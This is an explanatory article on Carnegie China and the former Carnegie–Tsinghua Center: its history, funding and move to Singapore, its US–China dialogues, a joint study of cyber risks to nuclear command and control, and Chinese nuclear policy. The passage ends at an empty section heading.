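# Carnegie China and the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center: US–China dialogue on security and technology

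## How the centre was set up in Beijing and why it moved to Singapore

Carnegie China is the East Asian research centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington-based think tank that the industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded in 1910. The centre opened in Beijing in April 2010 as the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, a joint venture with Tsinghua University. It had taken its present name by August 2022, and its office is now in Singapore. Its scholars write about Chinese foreign policy, economics, energy and nuclear weapons, and it brings Chinese and American experts together for private talks. Much of the Endowment's research on Chinese AI comes from separate programmes in Washington.

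A few diplomatic terms recur in the centre's work. A Track 2 dialogue is a policy meeting between non-officials of two countries, who report back to their governments informally. A Track 1.5 dialogue also includes some serving officials, who take part in a private capacity. Between nuclear powers, such talks are partly meant to protect strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons.

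### The search for a Chinese partner

Around 2006 Jessica Mathews, then Carnegie's president, decided that the organisation would lose its relevance unless it had a presence and a point of view outside the United States. Paul Haenle, the Beijing centre's founding director, gave this account to the charity evaluator GiveWell, which published its notes as *A conversation with Paul Haenle on April 22, 2014* (2014). Using its existing Moscow centre as the model, Carnegie opened centres in Beirut in 2006 and Brussels in 2007. At about the same time, it took on a Chinese partner, the China Reform Forum. This think tank belonged to the Central Party School, where the Communist Party trains its officials.

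By the time Haenle arrived, Carnegie was thinking about a university instead. Douglas Paal, a Carnegie vice president who had advised two presidents on Asia, worked out the arrangement with Yan Xuetong, the director of Tsinghua's Institute of International Studies and one of China's best-known scholars of foreign policy. Tsinghua also had political weight, since Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping both studied there. Paal found the centre's director too. Haenle told Catherine Wong, in *Why veteran US diplomat Paul Haenle moved to China*, that Paal had approached him with the plan when Haenle was leaving the White House. Haenle had spent two years there as the National Security Council's director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, under George W. Bush and then Barack Obama, and had represented the White House in the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme.

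The centre launched on 14 April 2010. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) announced a cooperative agreement with Tsinghua's School of Humanities and Social Sciences, and presented the centre as part of its plan to become the first "truly multinational—ultimately global—think tank". Carnegie ran the centre day to day, with Haenle as director. Two Tsinghua professors also took senior posts. Yan became president of the management board, and Zhao Kejin, an associate professor who had written a book on lobbying in the US Congress, became deputy director. The research covered arms control, trade, climate and energy, and regional problems such as North Korea, Afghanistan and Iran. Both governments could acknowledge these as shared problems. The list did not include China's domestic politics.

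### Money, staff and the host's say

The centre was small, with an annual budget that Haenle put at a little under $2 million in 2014. GiveWell recorded nine resident scholars from Tsinghua, eight Chinese and one American, who ran research programmes for the centre on top of their teaching. Two more Chinese scholars came from outside the university, and Haenle had his own research programme. He hoped eventually to have ten Chinese and ten international scholars in residence, which would have needed a bigger budget.

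Most of the start-up money came from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a separate grant-making foundation with the same founder as the Endowment. It gave a three-year grant, then extended it by three years after one of its programme officers visited Tsinghua. More came from embassies in Beijing, private donors and the Endowment's own capital. Haenle also hoped for Chinese money. In March 2015 the foundation Good Ventures gave $100,000 over two years for Carnegie's work in China and India combined.

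Chinese law required foreign think tanks to have a partner institution, Haenle explained in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Haenle, July 8, 2015* (2015), and Beijing was the only Carnegie centre that had one. Carnegie could still choose what kind of partner to have. Most Chinese think tanks belong to a ministry, which funds them and often sets their research agenda. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, for example, is a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, which Haenle likened to the CIA, and its staff can expect pressure to keep to the party line. A university answers to the Ministry of Education, which cared much more about the structure of Carnegie's partnership than about the topics of individual seminars. Professors therefore had more room to disagree with one another, and with official policy, in front of foreigners.

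Because the centre was based at a university, it could not send papers directly to policymakers the way a ministry's own think tank can. Carnegie relied instead on its Chinese scholars, whom the government often asked for briefings and advice.

Haenle (2015) gives the best description of how the partners shared control, in *A Reference Point for Internationalizing Chinese Think Tanks*, written for the Chinese site China.org. By then the centre had fourteen scholars in Beijing, eleven of them Chinese, and Pang Xun of Tsinghua was deputy director. Haenle wrote that the staff made sure their Tsinghua partners had an equal role in setting the agenda and approved of the centre's activities. The staff also followed the guidance of the Chinese scholars "in order to avoid and navigate sensitivities and challenges". Haenle presented this as a strength, and it probably did help the centre get things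 done in Beijing, but his account also implies that the host could stop an event.

The Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, also had a centre at Tsinghua, but it partnered with the university's school of public policy and management and worked more on China's domestic economy and demographics. Carnegie partnered with Tsinghua's international relations scholars. Haenle told GiveWell that this made Carnegie the only international think tank in China with a foreign policy focus, though the two centres cooperated on climate and some economic questions. Carnegie's focus helped it when political conditions worsened, because Chinese officials tended to find international topics less sensitive than domestic ones.

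### Criticism of the arrangement

American critics of such ventures worried mainly about Chinese influence on American institutions. *Think Tanks*, a chapter in a Hoover Institution report on Chinese influence, called think tanks "high-value targets" for lobbying by foreign governments, including China's, because they strongly shape American opinion and policy. In a revised version from 2020, the Hoover Institution set out the usual safeguard, that a think tank should refuse money from a funder who tries to interfere with its research. This rule is less useful when the pressure comes from a host who controls the premises and employs most of the scholars.

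Carnegie's ties to China drew their sharpest public questioning on 24 February 2021, when William Burns, its president since 2015, appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee as the nominee to direct the CIA. Senator Marco Rubio asked why Carnegie had taken money from the China–United States Exchange Foundation, which Burns had acknowledged was part of the United Front, the Communist Party's system for winning over or neutralising outsiders. Burns replied that he had inherited the relationship and had ended it soon after taking over because of that connection. Rubio also objected to a 2019 trip on which congressional staff had met Chinese party figures. Burns defended the trip, saying that Carnegie had organised it with the Aspen Institute, that the House Ethics Committee had approved it in advance, and that the staff had been able to raise American complaints directly with their Chinese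 counterparts.

Rubio then turned to Tsinghua, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had rated a very high risk because of its defence research and alleged involvement in cyber-attacks. He noted that seven of the centre's scholars worked at the university and had ties to the party, the Washington Examiner reported in *Biden CIA pick pushes back on concerns about Carnegie Endowment's China connections*. The newspaper also reported that the firm of Zhang Yichen, a Chinese financier whom Burns had welcomed to Carnegie's board in 2016, had given Carnegie hundreds of thousands of dollars, some of which helped fund the Beijing centre.

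Rubio had one detail wrong, since the centre was already five years old when Burns joined Carnegie. But he was right to ask what conditions the Chinese side had imposed. Burns did not list any. He said that he had been very careful to keep the work independent, and that Carnegie would leave the moment its scholars could not work freely or began to censor themselves. That standard is clear but hard to apply, because self-censorship, such as not proposing a seminar, leaves little trace. Haenle's 2015 article comes closer to answering Rubio's question than Burns's testimony did. A centre that wanted its ideas to reach the Chinese leadership could hardly have done without people with party ties.

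Outside work creates a different kind of dependence. According to *Paul Haenle*, a biographical note from the Chinese business publication Caixin, Haenle was also Asia-Pacific chairman of the advisory firm Teneo and a senior adviser at the consultancy Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, where he helped American and foreign companies with cross-border strategy. Someone who advises firms on dealing with governments may have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them. That is a reason to disclose such work, as Haenle's published biographies do, but it is not evidence that any client affected the centre's work. Haenle was not unusual in having outside roles, as Evan Feigenbaum, the Carnegie vice president who oversees its Asian work, is also a senior adviser to a London advisory firm, according to *Evan Feigenbaum*, a May 2024 biography from the speakers' bureau WWSG.

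### When the Beijing centre ended

Carnegie seems never to have announced the end of its partnership with Tsinghua, so the date has to be inferred from the centre's name. The centre celebrated its tenth anniversary in April 2020, and Carnegie Endowment's *2020 Annual Report* (2020) credited the "support from partners at Tsinghua University". Carnegie Endowment's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), which covers events up to mid-December, still lists Haenle as director of the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center and Beijing as one of six global centres. The new name appeared on a partner page, ChinaFile's *Carnegie China*, by 9 August 2022, and in Carnegie Endowment's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) at the end of that year. The name therefore changed between December 2021 and August 2022. The partnership probably lapsed at around the same time, though the new name doesn't prove it.

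Haenle set up the Singapore office in 2023, after the name change, and took a visiting post at the National University of Singapore. Work in Beijing wound down more slowly. Feigenbaum's biography of May 2024 listed him as still overseeing work there, and in December 2024 Carnegie China described itself on Carnegie's website as having "Activities in Singapore and Beijing". Feigenbaum's current biography, Carnegie Endowment's *Evan A. Feigenbaum*, lists offices only in Washington, New Delhi and Singapore. "Moved" is slightly misleading, because Carnegie gave up a Chinese host and opened an office elsewhere but kept holding meetings in China.

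### Why it ended

No cause for the move is on the public record, which is odd because Carnegie openly explained the loss of its Moscow centre in the same year. The Russian government ordered that centre to close in April 2022, after twenty-eight years. Carnegie announced the order at once in its *Statement on the Closing of the Carnegie Moscow Center* (2022), which included a protest from its new president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. His letter in the 2022 annual report discusses Moscow at length but does not mention Tsinghua. Most likely, Beijing gave no such order. But Carnegie's silence is weak evidence either way, because it had much more to lose by complaining about China, where it still wanted to hold dialogues, than about Russia, which had already thrown it out.

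The reason for the move therefore has to be inferred, and the usual explanation is China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which took effect on 1 January 2017. It moved supervision of foreign non-profits from the Ministry of Civil Affairs to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. A foreign organisation can either register an office, which requires a Chinese "professional supervisory unit" to vouch for it, or work with a Chinese partner on a temporary permit that lasts up to a year. The German Marshall Fund's *Hope Is With the People* found that registering an office generally took six to twelve months, though the process nominally takes 60 days. By the second half of 2024, 758 foreign organisations had registered, of which 86 had since left. Estimates of the number active in the mid-2010s ranged from 1,000 to 6,000.

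In 2015 Haenle told Open Philanthropy that the draft law was causing anxiety because the police might assume that foreign groups had a hidden agenda. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Paul Haenle, January 26, 2016* (2016), he said that the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued documents on which topics universities could and could not discuss, and that an anti-corruption campaign had made officials afraid to sign anything. The centre was waiting longer for approval of its programmes, and he expected the law to make the delays worse.

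Still, the law is a poor explanation on its own. The centre kept its name and its partner for about five years after the law took effect. The police were not forcing out foreign policy organisations either. The German Marshall Fund found that trade and international relations were the two largest categories of foreign organisation in China by 2022, while health and education had lost ground. The law's effect on a centre like Carnegie's would have come through discretion. ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China's Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022) concludes that the law was deliberately written to leave local officials free to enforce unwritten limits. A university administrator nervous about a foreign partner could let an agreement expire without any change in the law, and Carnegie would have nothing to announce. This explanation is plausible, but there is no document to support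 it.

The pandemic fits the dates better. China's border controls kept out the foreign visitors the centre's work depended on, and by 2021 its student programme was running online. ChinaFile counted 22 temporary activities by foreign non-profits in June 2022, against 48 in June 2017, when the permit system had only just started. A Beijing office that Americans could barely reach was much less useful than before, and Singapore was an obvious alternative. But closed borders don't explain as well why Carnegie dropped Tsinghua as a partner, since it could have left the agreement dormant and waited.

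Pressure from Washington would explain the end of the partnership with Tsinghua. Rubio's questions came roughly a year before the new name appeared, and his most damaging material concerned the university. Taking Tsinghua's name off the centre removed that problem and left the dialogues intact, since Carnegie held many of them with other Chinese institutes. However, Carnegie's 2021 report, issued months after the hearing, still used the Tsinghua name, with no sign that Carnegie was embarrassed by it, and nobody at Carnegie has publicly linked the hearing to the name change.

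Lack of money seems an unlikely reason for the move. In the 2021 financial year, the Carnegie Corporation of New York was still among the Carnegie Endowment's largest donors, giving $2 million or more across several programmes, including the Beijing centre. On the available evidence, the pandemic probably made the Beijing office dispensable at a time when the Tsinghua connection had become awkward in Washington, and possibly in Beijing too. It is not known which side withdrew first.

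### Carnegie China in Singapore

Haenle later left for the bank JPMorganChase. On 3 December 2025 Carnegie named Damien Ma as his successor (*Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director*, 2025). Ma had led MacroPolo, a think tank on the Chinese economy within the Paulson Institute in the United States, and before that had been an analyst at the political risk firm Eurasia Group. He works from Singapore. In the same announcement, Feigenbaum described the centre as combining research by "East Asia-based scholars" with a "program of dialogues in China". At Tsinghua, the centre had carried out both its research and its dialogues in Beijing, and most of the researchers were Chinese. It now does most of its writing outside the control of a Chinese host, and Carnegie travels to China for the dialogues.

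A few people have been with the centre in both periods. Michael Pettis, an economist on the 2010 founding list, still writes from Beijing. Tong Zhao, who studies nuclear weapons, worked there before moving to Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

The new recruits came mostly from Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment took on the first two, Chong Ja Ian and Evan Laksmana, as nonresident scholars in 2022, before the Singapore office existed, to study how countries in the region were responding to tension between the United States and China. Chong, Feigenbaum and Elina Noor later produced a series called *China Through a Southeast Asian Lens*, which the centre launched in Singapore with a local institute, ISEAS–Yusof Ishak. Its premise is that countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia have to live with China whatever Washington decides, and that people there see things both Americans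 and Chinese miss. Readers learn less from this work about what Chinese officials think than they would from eleven scholars in Beijing, but they can use it to check what those officials tell foreigners. A joint centre was badly placed to provide that check.

The centre's tone has changed along with its staff. In 2015 Haenle called the Tsinghua partnership "win-win" and wrote about helping the Chinese government anticipate crises. As of October 2026 Carnegie China promises on its home page to "cast a critical eye on the country's strategic and economic trajectory". Its recent work is mostly about China's own economy and power. Ma has asked whether data centres could use up China's surplus renewable electricity, Zhao whether its small nuclear reactors will ever be profitable, and Pettis who will bear the cost of its next debt clean-up. Other pieces from 2026 cover Vietnam's drift towards Beijing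 and China's exposure to energy shocks from the war in Iran. In 2026 the centre also held a meeting of think tanks from China, the United States and Southeast Asia.

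## How the dialogues and public outreach work

Haenle told GiveWell in 2014 that when he worked at the White House, he often found talks with Chinese officials stilted and confined to talking points. Western delegations flew in for a day or two, listened to speeches and left. After he moved from government to unofficial dialogue, he could speak directly with experts. When North Korea sank a South Korean ship, he asked Chinese specialists how Beijing saw the incident and told them how Washington saw it, which he said he could not have done in his old job.

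### A meeting step by step

In June 2015 the centre held a Track 2 meeting in Beijing about Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, planned for that September. As hosts, Carnegie's staff and their Tsinghua partners chose the subject and invited the participants. The Americans included Carnegie scholars based in the United States, and the Chinese came from think tanks and universities. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, each participant described what they hoped the visit would achieve and what might get in the way, and the group then looked for ways to avoid those problems. Participants were expected to take the conclusions to policymakers in their own countries.

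The dialogues depend on that last step because nobody in the room can commit a government to anything. Organisers therefore want participants whom officials already listen to, or who may soon be officials. Haenle cited, among others, a scholar from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who spent a week at the centre meeting Chinese experts and officials. A week after the visit, Obama picked him for a senior defence post on the National Security Council.

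Participants normally speak off the record, so they can try out ideas that their own government has not approved. The rule has to protect the speaker more than the content of the discussion, because participants need to be able to report some of what they heard.

The organisers differ a lot in what they write down. The June 2015 meeting is public knowledge mainly because Haenle described it to a funder. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy, or NCAFP (2026), published a report on US–China relations as its writers' own notes and observations, and warned that it was "not a consensus document". The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) goes much further, giving a text that both delegations accepted after two days of off-the-record talks in October 2024 and naming the delegates. An agreed text is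 probably more useful to an official because it shows what well-connected Chinese are willing to sign, though people who need both governments' goodwill are unlikely to sign anything surprising.

Chinese participants often have closer ties to officials than their American counterparts do. *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) draws on a Track 1.5 series whose two Chinese partners were think tanks affiliated with the military and the foreign ministry. Some Chinese participants use these meetings to send messages. Zhang Tengjun, of a Chinese foreign policy institute, told the state newspaper China Daily that Track 1.5 lets policymakers convey authoritative information in an unofficial setting. Track 2 can serve the same purpose. According to The Asan Forum, a senior Chinese participant used a virtual Track 2 session in December 2020 to say that China was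 ready to work together, at a time when Beijing was anxious for a signal from Joe Biden's incoming team. American organisers sometimes meet officials directly, as in October 2025, when the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations combined its annual security dialogue in Guizhou with meetings with senior Chinese officials.

### Carnegie's meetings since 2024

Carnegie China's regular partner is now the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS), a think tank under the Shanghai city government. Government think tanks like SIIS have less freedom than universities but more direct access to policymakers. Carnegie China says its series with SIIS gathers experts quickly at "critical moments in global affairs" and produces timely analysis.

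A Carnegie delegation visited SIIS in March 2024, and the two institutions held a dialogue on bilateral relations that October. They met again in Shanghai on 27 April 2025, after Washington and Beijing had raised tariffs on each other above 100 per cent that month. The notice that SIIS (2025) posted eighteen days later gives only the theme ("A New Framework for China-US Relations"), a few general remarks by the two opening speakers and a list of topics. It does not describe any proposals about tariffs.

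A better-documented meeting took place on 26 and 27 September 2024, with one session on bilateral relations and one on Russia's war in Ukraine. The co-host was Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), so Carnegie was working with the university again about two years after dropping Tsinghua from its center's name. CISS (2024) lists ten Chinese participants and three Americans, besides the two chairs, Da Wei of CISS and Carnegie's Evan Feigenbaum. The Ukraine session covered nuclear deterrence, the energy trade and each country's role in the war. In CISS's summary, the Chinese experts "reiterated China's neutral stance" and called for peace talks, which is Beijing's public position. The summary does not include the American response. Either the discussion was less candid than the format allows, or CISS left the candid parts out of its summary.

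Zhao Long, a SIIS scholar who took part in the September meeting, later shared his views publicly. In February 2025 he appeared in Washington with Eric Ciaramella of Carnegie, who had also been at the meeting, and Pavlo Klimkin, a former Ukrainian foreign minister. Carnegie China called the event "unprecedented". *Is China Willing to Influence Russia on the Ukraine War?* (Nakashima, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), written by the speakers and their moderator, describes Beijing as trying to navigate the situation, especially the discussions between Washington and Moscow. This is the closest thing to the "timely analysis" that Carnegie promises from its dialogues, and readers can at least see a Chinese expert face questions from a Ukrainian.

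Carnegie returned to Tsinghua on 15 October 2025 to discuss trade rules, India and groupings such as the BRICS. CISS (2025) counted this as the fourth exchange with Carnegie in three years. The public record for 2026 is even thinner. Photographs on Carnegie China's home page are captioned "2026 Reengagement Track II" and "2026 China-U.S.-Southeast Asia Trilateral Think Tank Meeting". Neither meeting seems to have led to a published report. The three-way format fits the centre's new interest in Southeast Asia, whose experts are not included in a bilateral dialogue.

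### The joint study of hacking and nuclear weapons

The most substantial joint work by Carnegie and SIIS is a study of what happens when one nuclear power hacks into another's nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, computers and communications through which leaders detect an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. Carnegie's nuclear and technology programmes in Washington led the American side. The Beijing centre played a small part through Tong Zhao, who was then based there and was among the experts the Chinese team consulted.

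*China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) uses only public sources, so that people without security clearances can discuss the subject in both languages. The Chinese and US teams first met in Washington in March 2017, met five more times in Beijing and Shanghai by November 2019, and then held more than ten seminars online. Their advisers included a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command and, on the Chinese side, professors from the military's National Defense University. The two teams went through the translation word by word.

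The Carnegie Corporation of New York helped pay for Carnegie's work. SIIS's president thanked the China–United States Exchange Foundation for supporting his institute's share. Six weeks before the study came out, Burns had told the Senate that he had ended Carnegie's own relationship with the foundation. However, the foundation was still helping to pay for a joint Carnegie project.

The danger described in the study starts with ordinary espionage. American hackers might enter a Chinese early-warning network to find out whether China is preparing to launch. Reading the network and disabling it require much the same access, so a spy who got in could later do either. One veteran operator told the researchers, "when you are in, you are in". Chinese technicians who found the intrusion could not quickly tell its purpose or be sure who was behind it. In a crisis, they might assume that the Americans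 were about to blind them before a strike. China's leaders would then fear losing their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. They could put forces on higher alert, let local commanders launch on their own authority, or in the worst case fire first. The same could happen if Chinese hackers entered an American network.

Shared equipment makes this worse. China may run its conventional and nuclear missiles through one command system, and the United States plans to connect its nuclear communications to a network serving all its forces. An attack meant only to slow conventional missiles could therefore look like an attack on the nuclear force. The authors also noticed that Chinese experts think of their country as the weaker side in cyberspace and assume Americans know China could not disarm them. China may therefore underestimate how alarming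 its spying looks in Washington.

Both teams agreed that the two governments should start by addressing unintended escalation. They also agreed that third parties were extremely destabilising, since a hacker can pose as someone else. The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, for example, planted false clues pointing to North Korea, but investigators eventually traced the attack to Russians.

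The Chinese and American participants split over the most ambitious proposal, a pledge to stay out of the core of each other's nuclear systems. The Chinese generally liked it. The Americans thought it inadvisable or impractical because it would weaken deterrence, neither side could verify it, and they doubted that China would keep its word. The Americans were keen to restrain hackers who work from a country's territory or with its tools, but the Chinese doubted that this was feasible in the current political climate. Each side seems to have favoured the proposal that would restrict the other more. An underlying disagreement is that Chinese officials want trust before they settle specific problems, while American officials expect trust to come from settling them.

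The remaining recommendations are more modest. Each government should review its cyber operations for political, technical and legal consequences before approving them, and only leaders with authority over nuclear use should be able to order an attack on nuclear command systems. A country that finds an intruder in a core system should be able to tell the other side, which would then withdraw or explain itself. Another proposal is to consider a ban on attacking early-warning satellites. In *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021), Perkovich and Levite, the two lead American authors, urged each government to act without waiting for the other.

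Neither government is publicly known to have adopted any of these measures because of the study. In June 2026, the NCAFP report still called for high-level channels to handle cyber incidents. The lack of a public response doesn't rule out the internal reviews, which were designed so that a government could carry them out in secret. It is evidence against adoption of the pledge and the warning system, since both require the other side to know about them.

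### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks on AI

CISS has a longer-running and narrower dialogue with the Brookings Institution on AI in national security. It began in October 2019 and had reached fourteen rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for it, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The teams meet in third countries, but met online during the pandemic.

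This series has kept to one subject with much the same people, whereas Carnegie's meetings take up a new subject each time. Early on, the participants found that they were using words differently and so could not tell whether they disagreed. According to Brookings (2025), they therefore wrote a glossary of AI terms, which they published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that working on definitions helped each side see where their ideas of risk actually diverged.

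Xiao and Zhu, writing from the Chinese side in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, say that the discussions "progressed haltingly" up to 2024 as the rivalry deepened. Carnegie also has its own AI talks, which Scott Singer convenes from the Endowment's technology programme. Singer (2026) urged the two governments to start talking about AI that May, arguing that conditions were much better than in 2024.

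### Visitors, publishing and students

The Beijing centre also tried to reach people who would never attend a closed dialogue. Its Distinguished Speakers Program took former senior US and European officials around China for a week, with stops in central and western cities, to meet officials, students, journalists and business executives. The centre regularly hosted congressional delegations, one of them led by the House majority leader. In 2011 a Tsinghua scholar asked Carnegie to help fund an annual national conference on Chinese foreign policy, which had admitted only Chinese experts for ten years. Carnegie persuaded the organisers to admit an equal number of foreigners.

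Carnegie translated and edited Chinese scholars' commentaries for its international website, and its own scholars gave interviews to the Chinese press and posted on Weibo, a Chinese equivalent of Twitter. Haenle told Open Philanthropy that engaging with Chinese media was worthwhile because Chinese leaders increasingly had to take public opinion into account, as they had on the environment.

Carnegie can show that it ran these activities, but an outsider cannot tell how many people they reached. ChinaFile lists twelve episodes of the centre's podcast, *China in the World*, between June 2021 and November 2023, three of which look back over ten years of trade, diplomacy or dealings with North Korea. There seem to be no public audience numbers for the podcast, follower counts for Weibo, totals for the delegations or figures for the Young Ambassadors programme, a student internship that Carnegie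 China still lists on its website.

### Whether the dialogues change policy

Haenle made two specific claims of influence to the people behind Good Ventures' grant. The first concerned the June 2013 summit at Sunnylands, California, where Obama and Xi agreed that North Korea was an area for closer cooperation. Carnegie's scholars had written editorials and held discussions on the subject after North Korea's third nuclear test, four months before the summit. Haenle told GiveWell that, according to feedback Carnegie received, the secretary of state, the ambassador to the United Nations and the team preparing Obama had read their work. This may well be true, but it does not show that the work changed the summit. The nuclear test alone would very likely have put North Korea on the agenda.

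The second claim is easier to test. Yukon Huang, a Carnegie scholar and former World Bank country director for China, argued in the press that China's new Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank should not copy the World Bank's full-time board of directors, which he thought created needless paperwork. In its notes from July 2015, Open Philanthropy wrote that Chinese policymakers "have followed his recommendation", and in the next paragraph that such recommendations are "likely to be adopted". The bank did open with a non-resident board. But China had its own reasons to want a cheaper bank whose managers had more freedom, and Haenle offered no evidence that Huang's advice was decisive. Even if it was, Huang gave that advice in published articles, not in a dialogue.

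Good evidence that a dialogue influenced policy would include a dated record of someone raising an idea there before their government held it, and a witness or document from inside the government connecting the two. The idea would also have to be unusual enough that officials were unlikely to reach it on their own. Haenle came close to providing such evidence when he said that senior American officials had heard Chinese concerns at Carnegie roundtables and addressed them in speeches as soon as a week later, but he didn't name a speech that readers could check.

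The case that the AI dialogue influenced official talks is somewhat stronger. DefenseScoop (2024) reported the claim that AI would probably not have been among the seven results of Biden and Xi's meeting in late 2023 without earlier unofficial work. The dates fit, because the experts had been talking for four years by then. But the dates also fit a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT had made AI an obvious topic for any summit that year.

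Sceptics can point to the US–China rivalry, which RAND's review of these dialogues concluded was breeding mistrust and "stifling the impacts" of both Track 1.5 and Track 2. The review still favoured a new Track 2 effort on long-term coexistence. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that talks about AI could disclose capabilities that a government has reason to keep secret. Governments can also talk to each other directly. Pacific Forum (2024) counted more than twenty official dialogue channels by late 2024, up from practically none below the most senior level in spring 2023.

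The organisers reply that they are not trying to make the two sides like each other. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), they say that mutual interest, "not mutual trust", has sustained the AI talks, and that experts can explore a question before governments have settled their positions. Haenle told GiveWell that direct results might not appear for several decades. This is possible, but it would leave funders with no way to test whether the work is effective.

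Their stronger argument is that official channels keep closing. A US–China working group on cybersecurity, set up in 2013, collapsed after the United States indicted five Chinese military officers. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then none for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume them only in May 2026. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had held their eleventh round by about autumn 2024, and they met three more times before summer 2026, while their governments held no AI talks.

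## Research on Chinese nuclear weapons, AI and the risk of war

The Beijing centre studied nuclear weapons from its first years. Lora Saalman, an American researcher there, analysed what Chinese experts wrote for one another in Chinese. In 2011 she described their suspicion of the Obama administration's review of nuclear policy, and in 2012 she edited *The China–India Nuclear Crossroads*, a book of essays by Chinese and Indian experts. She later joined the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, for which she wrote *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026).

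*Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016) collected essays by Chinese specialists, edited by Tong Zhao and Li Bin, a Tsinghua arms control scholar who trained as a physicist. Li argued that American and Chinese experts start from different ideas of security. American experts look for a country with the means and intention to attack, and plan against it. Chinese experts worry about a wider set of challenges, including their own country's technical backwardness, because they read modern Chinese history as proof that countries that fall behind get beaten. A government that thinks this way will want to master each new weapon in the laboratory but may see little need to build many. That fits China's small arsenal at the time but not its later expansion.

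### Zhao's explanation of the buildup

China had about 290 nuclear warheads in 2019 and has about 620 now, according to Hui Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026). Since 2020 it has built about 320 silos, the underground tubes that hold intercontinental missiles, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States and Russia each deploy around 1,800. Few Chinese warheads are ready to fire at short notice. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) estimates that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers.

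Zhao has spent much of his career trying to explain Chinese nuclear policy to Americans. He studied physics and international relations at Tsinghua, worked for the Beijing city government's foreign affairs office and earned a doctorate at Georgia Tech, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Tong Zhao*. He wrote reports on China's missile submarines and on missile defence before turning to China's nuclear buildup, and had moved from Beijing to Washington by then.

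Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, argues that Xi wants a bigger arsenal mainly because he thinks it will change how Washington treats China. Zhao finds that the buildup is poorly explained by the usual account, that China is reacting to American missile defences and precision weapons. The American improvements were gradual and fairly open. China did not rush to build in 1983, when Ronald Reagan announced his missile defence programme, or in 2002, when George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defences, so it is hard to see why it suddenly needed three silo fields at once. Silos are also a poor answer to missile defence, because decoys, manoeuvring missiles and launches from directions that American radars cover badly would probably get more warheads through for the same money.

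Zhao also points to the surprise of Chinese experts. Shortly before foreign researchers found the silos, senior specialists, some of them military, were still saying that the existing deterrent was largely credible. After the discovery, Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills. Zhao reasons that if American weapons had been the main reason for building them, Beijing would have had good reason to say so and put pressure on Washington. But a government that habitually hides its nuclear forces might deny a silo field whatever its purpose, which weakens this argument.

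His positive evidence comes from Xi's instructions to the armed forces. In December 2012, within weeks of taking power, Xi told the missile force to become "powerful", a word his predecessors had rarely used for it. Three years later Xi made it a full military service, the Rocket Force, and told it to improve its capabilities for "strategic counterbalance". In 2016 he visited its headquarters and ordered faster work. The party's five-year plan called for a "high-level strategic deterrent", and in March 2021 Xi told military delegates to "accelerate" it, a word that was not in the plan.

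Zhao takes "strategic counterbalance" to mean that a visibly strong China can make the United States accept its rise and stop trying to contain it or undermine party rule. He compares Xi with Mao Zedong, who went ahead with China's first nuclear test in 1964 because he thought the main use of the bomb was to scare people. Delaying the test until China was closer to having a usable weapon would have been safer, because the test exposed the programme to attack.

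### Who decides in Beijing

According to Zhao, earlier leaders restrained the military and listened to weapons scientists, many of whom had met Western counterparts and favoured arms control. Xi has removed much of that restraint. He gives broad instructions and demands loyalty, so officials would rather exceed what they think he wants than fall short of it. Around 2016 Chinese experts had a modest debate about whether to expand the arsenal, but Xi's personal interest made it irrelevant. Some senior civilians doubted that building the missile silos was wise, but they lost the argument and went quiet. Because secrecy rules had tightened, many specialists learned of the expansion from foreigners.

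Zhao thinks one result is an incoherent policy. The Rocket Force now uses slogans about fighting and winning wars, although Chinese experts have hardly discussed how nuclear weapons could win one. The slogans may be a display of loyalty to Xi more than a new doctrine. Zhao therefore warns foreign analysts against assuming that China has thought through the purpose of every new weapon.

Some of Zhao's account rests on private conversations that readers cannot check, though few people in Washington are as well placed to have had them. He acknowledges that Chinese officials have never explained how more warheads would get Washington to relax economic pressure or stop criticising the party. Soviet weapons did not stop Western sanctions or political pressure during the Cold War. Xi's policy therefore looks badly reasoned, but leaders do act on such beliefs, so this does not count against Zhao's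 account of the motive.

### The fear of losing the ability to retaliate

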